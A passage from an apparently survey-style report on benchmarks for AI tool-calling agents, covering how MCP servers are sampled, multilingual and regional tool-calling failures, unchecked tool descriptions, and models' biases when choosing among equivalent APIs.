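These rules are sensible if other researchers are to repeat a test, but they also bring back ToolBench's bias towards tools that anyone can call, and the effect may be large. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) examined 87 official servers that work entirely through a company's web API. All of them used authentication, most often an API key. Excluding every server that needs a key therefore removes practically all servers of this kind.

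Wang and colleagues call MCP-Bench's 28 servers representative, but in describing the collection they give only each category's share and no rule for choosing servers. Three of the servers are for software development, three for finance, four for media and entertainment, and one for divination. Stein classified 67% of published MCP tools under software and IT work. The two studies use different categories, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

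### MCP-Atlas

Bandi and colleagues looked for stable, well-documented servers that covered a range of functions, offered several related tools each, and suited realistic multi-step tasks. They wanted a representative sample of the MCP ecosystem, but these criteria favor servers that are useful for testing, and a typical server may well be unstable or poorly documented.

MCP-Atlas includes services that other builders avoided, such as Slack, Notion, Airtable and Google Workspace. According to Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, the builders filled such services with fixed data so that the correct answers stay the same. Including these services makes MCP-Atlas closer to office work than a collection of lookups that need no API key would be. But the tasks don't use the servers equally. The National Parks server is needed for 85 tasks and the Metropolitan Museum of Art's for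 66, compared with 48 for Slack and 40 for Google Workspace. The most heavily used server, needed for 155 tasks, belongs to Oxylabs and collects data from web pages.

For each task, the agent sees 6 to 37 tools, 15 on average. About four are necessary and the rest are distractors, plausible tools that don't help. In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, then the start date and locality of the company's own most engaging campaign. The agent needs one tool that searches research papers and two that search Notion. It also sees nine distractors: three other Notion tools, three for Slack, two that look up internet domains and one that reads a store of saved notes. Scale Labs reports that the model GLM 4.5 failed this task because it found the paper but looked for the campaign in the saved notes, found only records about a construction company and gave up.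 GPT-5 searched Notion and passed.

Adding distractors makes the test harder than giving the agent only the right tools, but the agent still chooses from about fifteen preselected tools. An agent on LiveMCPBench has to search all 527 tools. On the open internet, it would also have to choose between tools that do the same thing, since Tang and colleagues found at least one functional alternative for 98.5% of the tools they mapped.

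To score a task, a language model compares the agent's final answer with a list of facts it should contain. Each fact earns 1, 0.5 or 0, and the agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. Grading only the answer is fair to agents that find an unexpected route to it, but an agent that deleted a Notion page along the way would also lose no marks. Although many of MCP-Atlas's servers can change things, the score mostly measures how well an agent finds and combines information.

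The best agents now do this well. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first with 88.1%, followed by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. Each figure has a margin of about two points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain. The top score in the paper by Bandi and colleagues, which used results from May 2026, was 82.2%.

Some reported MCP-Atlas scores cover only part of the benchmark. Half of the 1,000 tasks are public, and the default set-up includes only 20 of the servers, leaving out those that need outside credentials or special data. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, used this default and found that it fully supported only 89 of the 500 public tasks. The paper used only those 89. This choice is clear and repeatable, but it removes most of the tasks that distinguish MCP-Atlas from benchmarks that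 don't require keys.

### Four hundred servers drawn at random

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) asked what a benchmark builder would get by picking servers at random. The official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026. Afsar drew a random sample of 400 from the 7,258 that were active, were published on NPM and ran on the user's own computer.

A script then tried each server once. It installed and launched the package, exchanged the protocol's required opening messages (the handshake), asked for the list of tools and checked that each tool's input definition was valid. Afsar supplied no passwords or keys and made no repairs.

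| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to complete the handshake | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

The servers that started offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a serious error in its input definition. The median server offered 8 tools, and the largest offered 300.

Afsar also found that 58.8% of the tools had no safety annotations, which are optional labels that tell an agent, for example, that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. Developers seem to decide whether to add them for the whole server at once, since 72 servers had labels on every tool, 122 had no labels, and no server had labels on only some tools.

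Other researchers have had similar trouble getting servers to run. *MAP* (2026), which presents a method for limiting what database servers can do, followed the documented set-up for 254 projects and got 123 working, or 48%. The rest had incomplete code or missing dependencies, or needed outside logins or specialised infrastructure. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 906, 1,040 and 1,912 servers from three sources and had 515 left after removing those it could not deploy. These samples differ too much from Afsar's to compare exact rates, but they make it unlikely that a faulty script caused most of Afsar's failures. Some of the 150 servers that failed in Afsar's test might have started on a second attempt, so 48.8% is a lower bound on the share that work.

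### Is the hand-picked set really different?

Afsar had earlier run the same script on 24 hand-picked reference and popular community servers. Sixteen of them (66.7%) started, and 41.5% of their tools lacked safety annotations. Afsar concludes that hand-picking raised the start rate by 17.9 points and lowered the share of tools without safety annotations by 17.3 points.

Twenty-four servers is a very small set for this purpose. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a proportion p measured on n cases, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the two start rates it comes to

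hand-picked: √(0.667 × 0.333 / 24) ≈ 9.6 points

random: √(0.488 × 0.512 / 400) ≈ 2.5 points

The standard error of the difference is √(9.6² + 2.5²) ≈ 9.9 points, so the gap of 17.9 points is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly less than the two or so that researchers conventionally want before they rule out chance. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 37 points, and the gap would have nearly disappeared if four fewer of the hand-picked servers had started. The calculation also treats the 24 as a random sample of the servers that someone might pick by hand, which they aren't.

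The evidence on annotations is even weaker. Developers label all of a server's tools or none, so the number of independent cases is closer to the number of servers than to the number of tools. The 41.5% comes from only 16 servers, which alone implies a standard error of about 12 points. In the random sample, one server supplied 300 of the 2,766 tools, so its developer's decision could have moved the 58.8% by almost 11 points.

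Afsar is probably right about the direction of both gaps, since people who maintain reference servers have good reason to keep them working and label them properly. But the claim to have measured the size of the selection effect is too strong. A larger hand-picked set, such as the 70 servers of LiveMCPBench, would give a better estimate for the annotations, though not for the start rate, because benchmark builders keep only servers that start.

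The dead servers also may not matter much. Nobody needs to know how well an agent uses a server that won't run, so leaving these out brings the sampling frame closer to any sensible target population. Leaving out servers that need credentials matters more, because people use them every day with their own accounts. The 13.3% in Afsar's draw probably understates how common they are, because the script never tested whether the tools worked, and a server can start and list its tools without a key but reject the first real request. This may be why Afsar's figure is so much lower than Mo and colleagues' estimate that most MCP servers need a key or an outside service.

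The draw also covers only one part of the registry, locally run NPM servers. These made up 30.7% of the entries in August 2026, down from 35.1% 39 days earlier, while servers available only as remote services rose from 42.6% to 49.7%. Remote servers may be no more reliable. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) found in four rounds of measurement in July 2026 that 41.6% of the confirmed internet-facing servers disappeared within three days. Many of those may have been short-lived experiments, unlike a company's official remote server. Afsar's results don't show how either kind of remote server would behave in a benchmark.

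### Repeated tools in the benchmark files

Afsar then compared the text of the 2,766 real tools with the tool definitions in two benchmarks that don't run on MCP servers. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models call functions correctly, and UltraTool tests planning and tool use. Afsar first counted and removed records whose name and description exactly matched an earlier record, then counted near-duplicates. Afsar scored each pair of texts from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same wording) by the words and two-word phrases they share, giving rare ones more weight. A tool counted as a near-duplicate if it scored 0.70 or more with at least one other tool.

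| Collection | Records | Exact repeats | Distinct tools | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real MCP servers | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2,756 | 2.8% |
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 2,724 | 16.7% |
| UltraTool (English) | 14,084 | 85.6% | 2,032 | 0.3% |

The exact repeats are partly a result of how benchmarks store their data. Each row of a benchmark file holds one task and the tools available for it. If a hundred tasks offer the same ten tools, the file has 1,000 tool records, of which 990 are repeats. Nothing is wrong with such a benchmark, and reusing tools across tasks may even be realistic. A server, by contrast, lists each of its tools once. Afsar acknowledges this and treats the figure mainly as a warning to anyone who computes statistics from the raw files. For example, someone calculating the share of BFCL's tools that only read data would count each tool once for every task that offers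 it.

The near-duplicates are more informative about variety. In BFCL, nearly all of them (16.4 of the 16.7 points) are in different tasks, so some tasks that look separate test almost the same function. Invented tools don't always have this problem, since UltraTool has fewer near-duplicates than the real servers.

Afsar found near-duplicates among the real tools only within single servers, where one developer had written a family of similar functions. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that almost every tool has an alternative, because Afsar's method compares only wording, and two developers can describe the same function in different words.

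A random draw is also a poor way to find copies, because both the original and the copy have to be in it. If a fifth of the 7,258 servers came in near-identical pairs, a draw of 400 would contain about two complete pairs on average. Both servers would start in perhaps one of those pairs, so finding no copies wouldn't be surprising. Afsar's result makes large families of copied servers unlikely, but smaller-scale copying could be common.

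### Operations that never become tools

A random sample of working MCP tools would still reflect which API functions the companies that build the servers chose to offer as tools. For example, GitHub's web API has more than 600 operations, but its official MCP server had 51 tools when Mastouri and colleagues examined it. Slack's API has over 200 methods, and its server had 8 tools.

Mastouri and colleagues started with the official servers in Anthropic's catalogue in July 2025. Of the 114 they could analyse, 88.6% relied wholly or partly on the REST API of the company behind the server. That share is high partly because they had already dropped companies without a public REST API. Of the 87 servers that relied entirely on the API, 92% did little more than pass requests to it and return the replies.

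For 42 servers, the tools could be compared with a full specification of the API. The median server exposed 19% of the available operations. The median was 68% for APIs with at most 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300. A language model did most of the matching between tools and operations. It found 84% of the correct matches in a hand-checked sample, so the true coverage may be slightly higher.

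The developers did not cut evenly. Multiplying the coverage rates that Mastouri and colleagues report by the number of operations of each type gives the mix before and after:

| Type of operation | In the companies' APIs | Exposed as MCP tools |
|---|---|---|
| Read (GET) | 3,418 (49%) | 663 (65%) |
| Create or change (POST, PUT, PATCH) | 2,679 (38%) | 293 (29%) |
| Delete (DELETE) | 867 (12%) | 57 (6%) |

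Read operations rise from half of the total to almost two thirds, and delete operations fall by more than half. (The second row includes read tools that use POST.) The subject of an operation mattered even more. On average, servers exposed 41% of a company's analytics operations but only 11% of those for managing users, 6% for authentication and 5% for permissions. Mastouri and colleagues interpret this as deliberate, and a company would understandably hesitate to let a language model grant access rights.

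Whether these omissions bias a benchmark depends on how the agent will be used. If it will use GitHub's official server, the hundreds of operations missing from that server are irrelevant. An agent that a company connects directly to its own API, however, may be able to delete records and change permissions, and MCP servers offer few tools of that kind for a benchmark to include.

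## What do English-only tasks and descriptions leave untested?

All the requests in ToolBench, and in most later benchmarks, are in English. An agent that scores well on these benchmarks may still translate a Spanish customer's order into English, or write a French sum of money with an English decimal point. Tests in other languages suggest that strong models' scores drop only slightly when just the conversation changes language, but drop more when the rules, records and number formats around the task change too.

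### One order for bread

Four parts of a tool call can be in different languages: the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments (the values the agent fills in) and the text the tool returns. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of a customer-service benchmark, describes it as common in practice for the conversation to be in Japanese while the tools, arguments and returned text are in English.

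Suppose a user tells an agent "Añade pan sin gluten a mi pedido" ("Add gluten-free bread to my order"). The agent has a shop's add_item tool, which takes one parameter, item. It understands the request and correctly chooses add_item, but calls it with item="gluten-free bread". The shop's product list is in Spanish, so its software finds no match for the English words and returns an error. The call should have been add_item(item="pan sin gluten").

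If the product list were in English, the first call would work and the second would fail. The agent has to work out from the description or earlier replies which language the shop's software requires. English-only benchmarks never test this, because the user's words are already in the right language.

The request and both calls come from *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, in which Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) call the error "argument language mismatch". They translated the English test conversations of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard into Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch, including values that a user would express freely, such as food items, but not names or fixed codes. They then kept the 832 turns in which at least one value needed translating or a baseline model had used the wrong language.

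In one test set, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, chose the right tool and named all required arguments in 91% of turns. It wrote the argument values in the right language in only 52% of turns, and the whole call was correct in 32%. In a second test set, the figures were 95%, 46% and 22%. A benchmark that checked only the choice of tool would have missed most of these failures.

The rates are high partly because of how the researchers picked the turns. The 832 selected turns make up about 16% of the dataset, and the model got the language wrong in roughly 40 to 50% of them. If the remaining turns contain few such errors, as the selection rule implies, the mismatch affects perhaps 6 to 8% of all turns, which is still a serious problem for a shop.

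Training removes much of the problem. After fine-tuning on Spanish examples, the best version of the model used the right language in 79% of the turns in the first test set, and 67% of its calls were entirely correct. Some of the improvement carried over to languages it had not trained on. In a separate comparison on the second test set, the average for Italian, Dutch and French rose from 46% to 58%. But fine-tuning also lowered the best version's score on English school mathematics from 70.8% to 62.2%.

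### How English are the datasets?

Zhang and Zhu built their International Tool Calling dataset to cover more languages and countries. They collected 49,937 APIs, 50.3% from RapidAPI and 31% from two Chinese marketplaces, Juhe Data and Xiarou. Their weekly stability checks reduced these to 3,571. Language models then used the remaining APIs to write 17,540 tasks in 29 languages. The APIs come from 40 countries.

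Even so, 69.5% of the tasks are in English and 20% are in Chinese. The other 27 languages make up the rest, and 21 of them have fewer than 100 tasks each. Spanish has 92, Arabic 89 and Zulu 2. The 16 tasks listed as Latin are probably mislabelled. Failing every Arabic task would lower a model's overall score by about half a percentage point.

The imbalance comes from how Zhang and Zhu assigned languages. For single-tool tasks, which make up four fifths of the dataset, they prompted the model to write in the language of the API's country, or in English if the API was global. They counted 64.2% of the APIs as global, most of them from American providers. China and the United States supplied 62% of the remaining 1,280 or so, which leaves the other 38 countries with an average of about 13 APIs each.

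This rule also excludes many situations the dataset was meant to cover. Zhang and Zhu give the example of a Japanese tourist who needs Chinese weather and travel services but writes in Japanese. The single-tool prompt produces Chinese requests for Chinese APIs, so a request like the tourist's could only come from the multi-tool tasks.

Zhang and Zhu measured the effect of language by fine-tuning small Qwen models on either all their training data or only the English part, then testing both versions on non-English tasks. They scored each call from 0 to 100 on whether it had the right tool, parameters and values. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 54.2 before fine-tuning, 79.6 after fine-tuning on English only and 88.8 after fine-tuning on all the languages.

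English examples therefore provided nearly three quarters of the improvement, presumably because much of what the model had to learn, such as the output format, is the same in every language. The last nine points are harder to interpret because the full training set was larger and, since language is tied to country, its extra examples also gave the model practice with more regional services. Training both versions on the same number of examples for the same tools would make the comparison fairer.

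Zhang and Zhu label all 20 earlier datasets they list as English-only, but at least one label is wrong. The documentation for ACEBench describes 4,538 APIs "in both Chinese and English", the same number as in Zhang and Zhu's table. AgentScope, a software library for building agents, also includes a separate file of Chinese tools for ACEBench. The list leaves out *CToolEval* (2024), a Chinese benchmark built on real APIs.

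The 20 are not independent either, because StableToolBench reuses ToolBench's APIs, Hammer takes its tools from APIGen, and RoTBench takes its tools from ToolEyes. The list supports the claim that English dominates the field, but not the claim that nobody had tested other languages.

### Translating one part at a time

A fully translated benchmark can show that agents do worse, but not which of the four parts caused the trouble. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, dealt with this by translating the parts in stages. They started from τ²-bench, an English benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and adapted it to Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Chinese. The underlying tasks and the correct outcomes stayed the same. The table shows average success on a single attempt:

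| What is in the other language | Success | Agents averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 3 |
| Conversation | 0.61 | 3 |
| Tool descriptions | 0.55 | 2 |
| Conversation, tools, policies and records | 0.51 | 3 |

The third row averages different agents from the others, which makes the apparent steady fall in success unreliable. It almost certainly omits Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the three agents, because only the other two, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, would average as low as 0.55. With English tools, those two averaged between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, so translated descriptions lowered their average by at most three points. The paper's detailed results include Kimi-K2.5, which averaged 0.78 with translated descriptions and 0.75 with English ones.

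Another experiment mixed several languages within one set of tools, as might happen if a company bought services from different countries. Average success fell from 0.68 with English tools to 0.55 with five languages, and most of the fall came with the second language. However, 0.68 is about ten points higher than the same two agents averaged with English tools elsewhere in the paper. If the lower figure is the right baseline, mixing languages did little harm. Each added language also brought three more translated tools, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more translated tools.

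The fall from 0.62 to 0.51 is more convincing because it covers the same three agents. Thai had the lowest average, 0.45, and Chinese the highest, 0.58. In the fully translated setting, agents skipped a required action about six times per 100 turns and broke a company guideline about as often, but got a tool's arguments wrong less than once. They could read the tool descriptions, but they were worse at following a long policy through a conversation.

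Some of that loss may come from the test itself, because a language model played the customer. An agent is likely to fail if the customer gives it the wrong order number, for example. The simulated customer made serious mistakes in 21% of the English conversations and in 23 to 31% of the fully translated ones.

Translation quality is another possible cause. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced the translations, and native speakers who reviewed about 1,000 passages found only four faults serious enough to change an action or result. But in a separate check, 19% of the items in the translated shop orders had a different product name from the one in the translated catalogue. The published scores come from the version before Nguyen and colleagues corrected these names.

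The mismatched names probably did not cause most of the loss. Vietnamese had 820 of them and Filipino only 140, yet Qwen3-235B succeeded on 29% of the shop tasks in Vietnamese and 26% in Filipino. If mismatched names had been the main problem, the success rate would have been lower in Vietnamese than in Filipino.

An English score still helps predict performance in other languages. Across the nine combinations of agent and business, success in English correlated strongly with success in each of the other languages (0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). This is only nine data points from three agents, but it suggests that an English benchmark may rank agents in roughly the right order while overstating how well they all do. The overstatement grows with the share of work done in other languages. If that share were 40% at a company, and the policies and records for that work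 were in the same languages, an 11-point loss would make the English score about 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 points too high.

### Why Arabic descriptions did more harm

Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*. They translated the Berkeley leaderboard's tests into Arabic and independently switched the language of the user's request, the tool definitions and the system prompt (the agent's general instructions). They ran all eight combinations on five open models and 14 kinds of task.

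Arabic requests lowered accuracy by 5 to 10% on average. Accuracy was higher with English requests in 350 of 392 paired comparisons, and with Arabic requests in 10. It was also higher with English tool definitions, by 322 comparisons to 37, and was usually lowest when both the request and the tools were in Arabic. The loss was smaller when the model only had to decide whether any tool was relevant. On tasks that needed several calls, accuracy typically fell from 70–95% to 50–75%.

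Counting wins shows whether an effect is consistent but not how large it is, since a win by half a point counts as much as a win by thirty. Still, the result for tool definitions looks different from the one for Southeast Asian languages. One likely reason is that Kubrak and colleagues also translated the parameter names, while Nguyen and colleagues kept English for all the names that programs use. Models are trained on a great deal of code with English names, and developers seldom write parameter names in Arabic. The models were also mostly smaller, two of them with only 4 billion parameters.

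The Arabic scores also depend more on translation. Software did most of the translating, with minimal human review, and the scoring compared the structure and values of each call with a reference answer. An agent could fail for choosing a good Arabic phrase that differed from the one in the reference. Kubrak and colleagues acknowledge both problems. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) concludes that tool calling does not transfer reliably across languages, a generalization that fits these results better than it fits Kimi-K2.5's.

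None of these studies changed only the text that tools return. In the Southeast Asian tests, the replies were translated along with the policies and records, so the effect of translating replies alone is unknown. This matters for real APIs because an agent often copies a value from one reply into its next call, and a translated product name or status can make that call fail.

### Language or region?

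An English catalogue may lack the services, place names and date formats used in other countries, and translating its tasks will not add them. A Thai request for the weather in Paris differs from an English one only in language, but a request to book a train from Bangkok needs a Thai rail service and Thai station names, and may give the year in the Buddhist calendar, in which 2026 is 2569. A catalogue can also include a local service without including requests in the local language. ToolBench has a Thai driving licence API, but its requests for that API are in English.

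Regional differences affect even translations of existing tasks. *J-tau* adapted 27 of 278 tasks that needed changes to suit Japan. It also repaired 18 tasks that were invalid in the original English benchmark, and two tasks needed both kinds of change. Comparing results on the unrepaired English version with results on the repaired Japanese one would therefore mix the effect of language with the effect of better tasks.

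Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) built *WORLDBENCH* without translation. It has 1,600 tasks in eight settings: American English, British English, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. For each setting, contributors invented 20 people with jobs and wrote tasks for them, and a language model then added more people and tasks in the same language. Local annotators checked whether the tasks were realistic, and the researchers kept 200 per setting. The agent works with spreadsheets, documents, email and calendars. It succeeds only if it completes the task and leaves every unrelated file unchanged.

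| Agent | US English | UK English | Average of the six others | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 58.4% | 56.8% | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.4% | 56.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 56.0% | 55.5% | 45.4% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.6% | 27.6% | 22.6% | 18.0% |

(The average includes Chinese.)

In one French task, an administrator checks a travel claim for 112 kilometres at €0.38 per kilometre. A French office would write the correct amount, in euros, as 42,56. An agent that writes 42.56 fails, even though it has understood the French and done the arithmetic correctly. This rule is strict for an email, since the treasurer would understand either version, but it makes more sense for a program that uses the comma as the decimal mark and might parse an English "1,250" as one and a quarter.

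Ranaldi and colleagues inspected 400 failed attempts. Wrong local conventions, mainly in dates and numbers, accounted for 6.8% of the failures in English and 21.4% in the other languages. If the same shares hold for Gemini-3.1-Pro, such errors would lower its score by about 3 points in English and 11 or 12 in the other languages. That difference would explain roughly three quarters of the 11-point gap in its scores. The estimate is rough because the 400 failures came from all the models, but it suggests that much of the apparent language problem comes from regional formats.

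Unlike in the translated benchmarks, the Italian tasks in this comparison are not versions of the British ones, so they may simply be harder. Ranaldi and colleagues balanced the topics, file types and number of steps, but they warn against attributing the gaps to language alone. The tools also work on files rather than web services. Many APIs require one date format from everyone, which would prevent some of these mistakes if the description states the format.

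Separating the effects of language and region would require requests in both English and Chinese for both American and Chinese services. Zhang and Zhu's dataset has too few cases where language and country don't match, because its main prompt ties the language to the country. Nguyen and colleagues come closest to isolating language because they keep the task fixed. But an agent could do well on their shop tasks in Thai without ever handling a Thai shop's tax rules or address format.

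### Which losses are shrinking?

Kimi-K2.5 did as well with translated tool descriptions as with English ones, so the problem with descriptions seems to be disappearing. Conversation in another language lowered the scores of the three agents in the Southeast Asian tests by only one point on average. Larger models also write arguments in the wrong language less often. Chauhan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, before any fine-tuning, used the right language in 42% of the turns in their second test set at 7 billion parameters, 46% at 14 billion and 60% at 32 billion. These models date from 2024, so newer ones probably make this mistake even less often, though no comparable test has confirmed it.

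There is less sign of progress when the whole setting changes language. Kimi-K2.5's score fell from 0.75 in English to 0.61 when Nguyen and colleagues translated everything, a larger drop than the average for the three agents. In the natively written tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro succeeded about twice as often as Llama-3.3-70B, but both did about 80% as well in other languages as in English. A stronger agent completes more tasks in every language, but on this evidence it does not close the gap between English and other languages.

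## What happens when nobody has checked the tools' descriptions and outputs?

If nobody has checked the tools, a benchmark score reflects the tools' faults as well as the agent's ability. A wrong description can make a good agent fail, while a poor agent can pass because a tool's false reply looks convincing. When several tools appear to offer the same thing, the agent may choose by wording instead of by what each tool does. In one experiment with real marketplace tools, changing only the descriptions cut the same agents' success rate from almost 90% to about 30%.

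ToolBench's filter removed dead, slow and error-returning APIs, but it did not check whether the descriptions were true, the data correct or the content fit to show a user. Tools are "unaudited" here if nobody has checked those three points. Formal checks don't settle them. Afsar found no serious errors in the input definitions of working MCP tools (though more than half lacked safety annotations), but that kind of check can confirm only that a parameter takes a number, not that the number means what the description suggests.

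### When the careful agent loses

Programmers label a function "Deprecated" to warn others to stop using it, usually because they plan to remove it. Qin and colleagues used a hotel service as an example in ToolBench's prompt, and two of its three functions carry this label. Judging by their names, those two list hotels and give their details, while the third only searches for locations. An agent that heeds the warning may be unable to find a hotel, but one that ignores it will succeed until the provider shuts down the old functions.

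The random longitude generator has a similar problem. Suppose a developer asks for a longitude between 100 and 120. The function takes a minimum and a maximum, but their descriptions refer to latitude, which never exceeds 90. An agent that takes the descriptions literally might conclude that the function can't do the job, while a less careful one fills in 100 and 120 and gets the right result. Current models would probably guess from the function's name that someone copied the wrong text, but many wrong descriptions can't be spotted this way.

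### Replies shortened before anyone asked

ToolBench also shortened long tool replies by deleting fields, then cut off anything past 1,024 tokens. ChatGPT had chosen in advance which fields to delete for each API, using the documentation, one example reply and three examples of shortening by experts, so ToolBench deleted the same fields from an API's long replies whatever the user had asked for.

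A field's importance depends on the question. For example, a search might return sixty hotels in alphabetical order, with prices and cancellation terms. If ChatGPT had marked the cancellation terms as unimportant, no agent could find a room with free cancellation. If the response were cut off after the twentieth hotel, an agent asked for the cheapest room would name the cheapest of the first twenty. A judge that saw only the shortened response could not detect either problem.

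Qin and colleagues report that human evaluators found that shortening the tools' replies kept the important information and removed the noise, but they give no error rate. The shortening probably did little harm to requests for a single fact near the top of a reply. Requests to compare, count or find the lowest value are more vulnerable because they need the whole list.

### How a false reply earns a pass

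ToolBench used ChatGPT to judge each attempt at least four times and took the majority vote. If the tools could help with a request, an attempt passed when its final answer completely resolved that request. The rules did not require the judge to check the tools' data against another source.

Suppose a currency API returns last year's exchange rate. An agent that repeats the rate has given a complete answer and will probably pass. If a second agent notices the old date and declines to answer, it may fail, because a refusal counts as a failure when the tools have provided "valid information". A separate score, the win rate, includes factuality among its criteria, but factuality there means an accurate account of what the agent did and what went wrong.

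Broken tools can also produce passes. Under the same rules, an agent passes if it tries all its APIs, gets nothing useful and gives up. This is fair to the agent, which can't repair the API, but the pass rate then includes some tasks that nobody completed.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass decisions. That is good evidence that it assessed the attempts much as people did, but it doesn't show that the answers were true.

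A little algebra shows what such errors do to a comparison. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really handles correctly, a the share of correct work that the benchmark marks as a failure, and b the share of incorrect work that it marks as a pass. The published pass rate is then

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

and the gap between two agents shrinks to (1 − a − b) times its true size. Take two agents that handle 80% and 60% of tasks correctly, and suppose that a is 10% and b is 20%. Their published scores are 76% and 62%, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 14. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not restore it. The formula also assumes that both agents suffer the same error rates. If careful agents lose more marks to wrong descriptions than careless ones do, the published ranking could even reverse the true one.

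### How many descriptions are wrong?

No one seems to have checked ToolBench's 16,464 API descriptions against what the APIs do, and outsiders can't read the code behind a RapidAPI service. The code for many MCP servers is public, so researchers can compare it with the descriptions.

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. Their checker asked a language model whether each description matched the code, then separately asked it to look for mismatches, because a model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. A further step resolved any conflict between the two answers. The checker found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools. Most concerned the tool's main function, and in many of these the description overstated what the code could do.

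Other mismatches involve side effects. In one example, a tool is described as a weather lookup, but its code also saves the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. An attacker could write such a tool, but so could a developer who added a feature and forgot to update the description. A benchmark that grades only the weather report would not detect these side effects.

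Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for a wider range of faults in 10,831 servers collected in March 2025. They had GPT-4o mini compare descriptions with code and sort the problems into 18 kinds. Some of the counts are:

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tool name repeated elsewhere | 7,894 |
| Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 |
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 |
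| Nothing about what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| Nothing about when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Behaviour missing from the description | 931 |
| Side effects missing from the description | 773 |
| Described behaviour missing from the code | 572 |

Generic tool names such as read_file are the most common problem but the least worrying. They are harmless until an agent sees two servers that use the same name for different tools. Descriptions that give the wrong meaning for a parameter are more serious because they can make an agent send the wrong value to the right tool. If each case is a separate server, as the paper's introduction implies, about 32% of servers have this fault.

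That share looks high beside the 9.93% that Shi and colleagues found, but their figure counts tools, and their servers averaged nearly nine tools each. If one tool in ten were faulty and the faults were spread at random, around 60% of such servers would have at least one faulty tool. The actual share would be lower because a small fraction of servers accounted for most of the faulty tools. The two results may therefore be compatible. Both depend on language models as checkers, and Wang, Li and colleagues give no error rate for theirs, a small model from 2024.

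### Choosing by wording

A wrong description does the most harm when an agent has to choose between tools, such as when it searches a whole catalogue. ToolBench's main tests largely avoided this problem because they gave each agent the APIs that ChatGPT had written the request for.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used ToolBench's collection of RapidAPI listings to study how models choose among APIs that do the same job. They assembled ten groups of five such APIs, for jobs such as weather forecasting or translation, and 100 requests for each group that any of its five APIs could satisfy. Each of seven models answered every request five times, with the list rotated so that each API came first once.

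If only function mattered, each API would get about 20% of the choices. Blankenstein and colleagues measured the departure from this as

½ × (|P₁ − 0.2| + |P₂ − 0.2| + … + |P₅ − 0.2|)

where P₁ to P₅ are the five APIs' shares. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If one API gets 60% and the others 10% each, it is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. The maximum, when one API gets everything, is 0.8.

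Averaged over the ten groups, the models' scores ranged from 0.25 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) to 0.37 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). On the same measure, scores for list position ranged from 0.17 (Qwen3 235B) to 0.50 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp), mostly because models chose tools near the top more often. Models relied more on position when no API stood out.

To find the cause, the researchers altered the listings. Replacing the descriptions and parameter texts with random characters moved 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs moved 34%. Changes to the names had smaller and less consistent effects. With the original listings, the similarity between a request and a description was the best predictor of a model's choice, but a linear model with seven such features explained less than 40% of the variation in choices.

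Familiarity may explain some of the rest. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one API, and that API's share of the choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Models may therefore favour marketplace tools that people have written about online, an advantage a private tool can't have.

A better description can also make models choose a tool more often, even if its code stays the same. Wang, Li and colleagues took ten groups of five real MCP servers with equivalent functions and rewrote one description in each group to remove its faults. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time. They compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, but *BiasBusters* shows that models don't choose at random. The right baseline is how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite, which they don't report.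 If it already favoured some of the ten servers, the true gain is smaller.

None of this proves that wording lowers scores. If five weather APIs are equivalent, an agent that always picks the same one does no worse. But Blankenstein and colleagues judged equivalence from the listings, without comparing live replies, so their groups may include weak tools with good descriptions. Measuring how much a bad choice hurts performance requires running the tools.

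### Ten tools that all offer Amazon data

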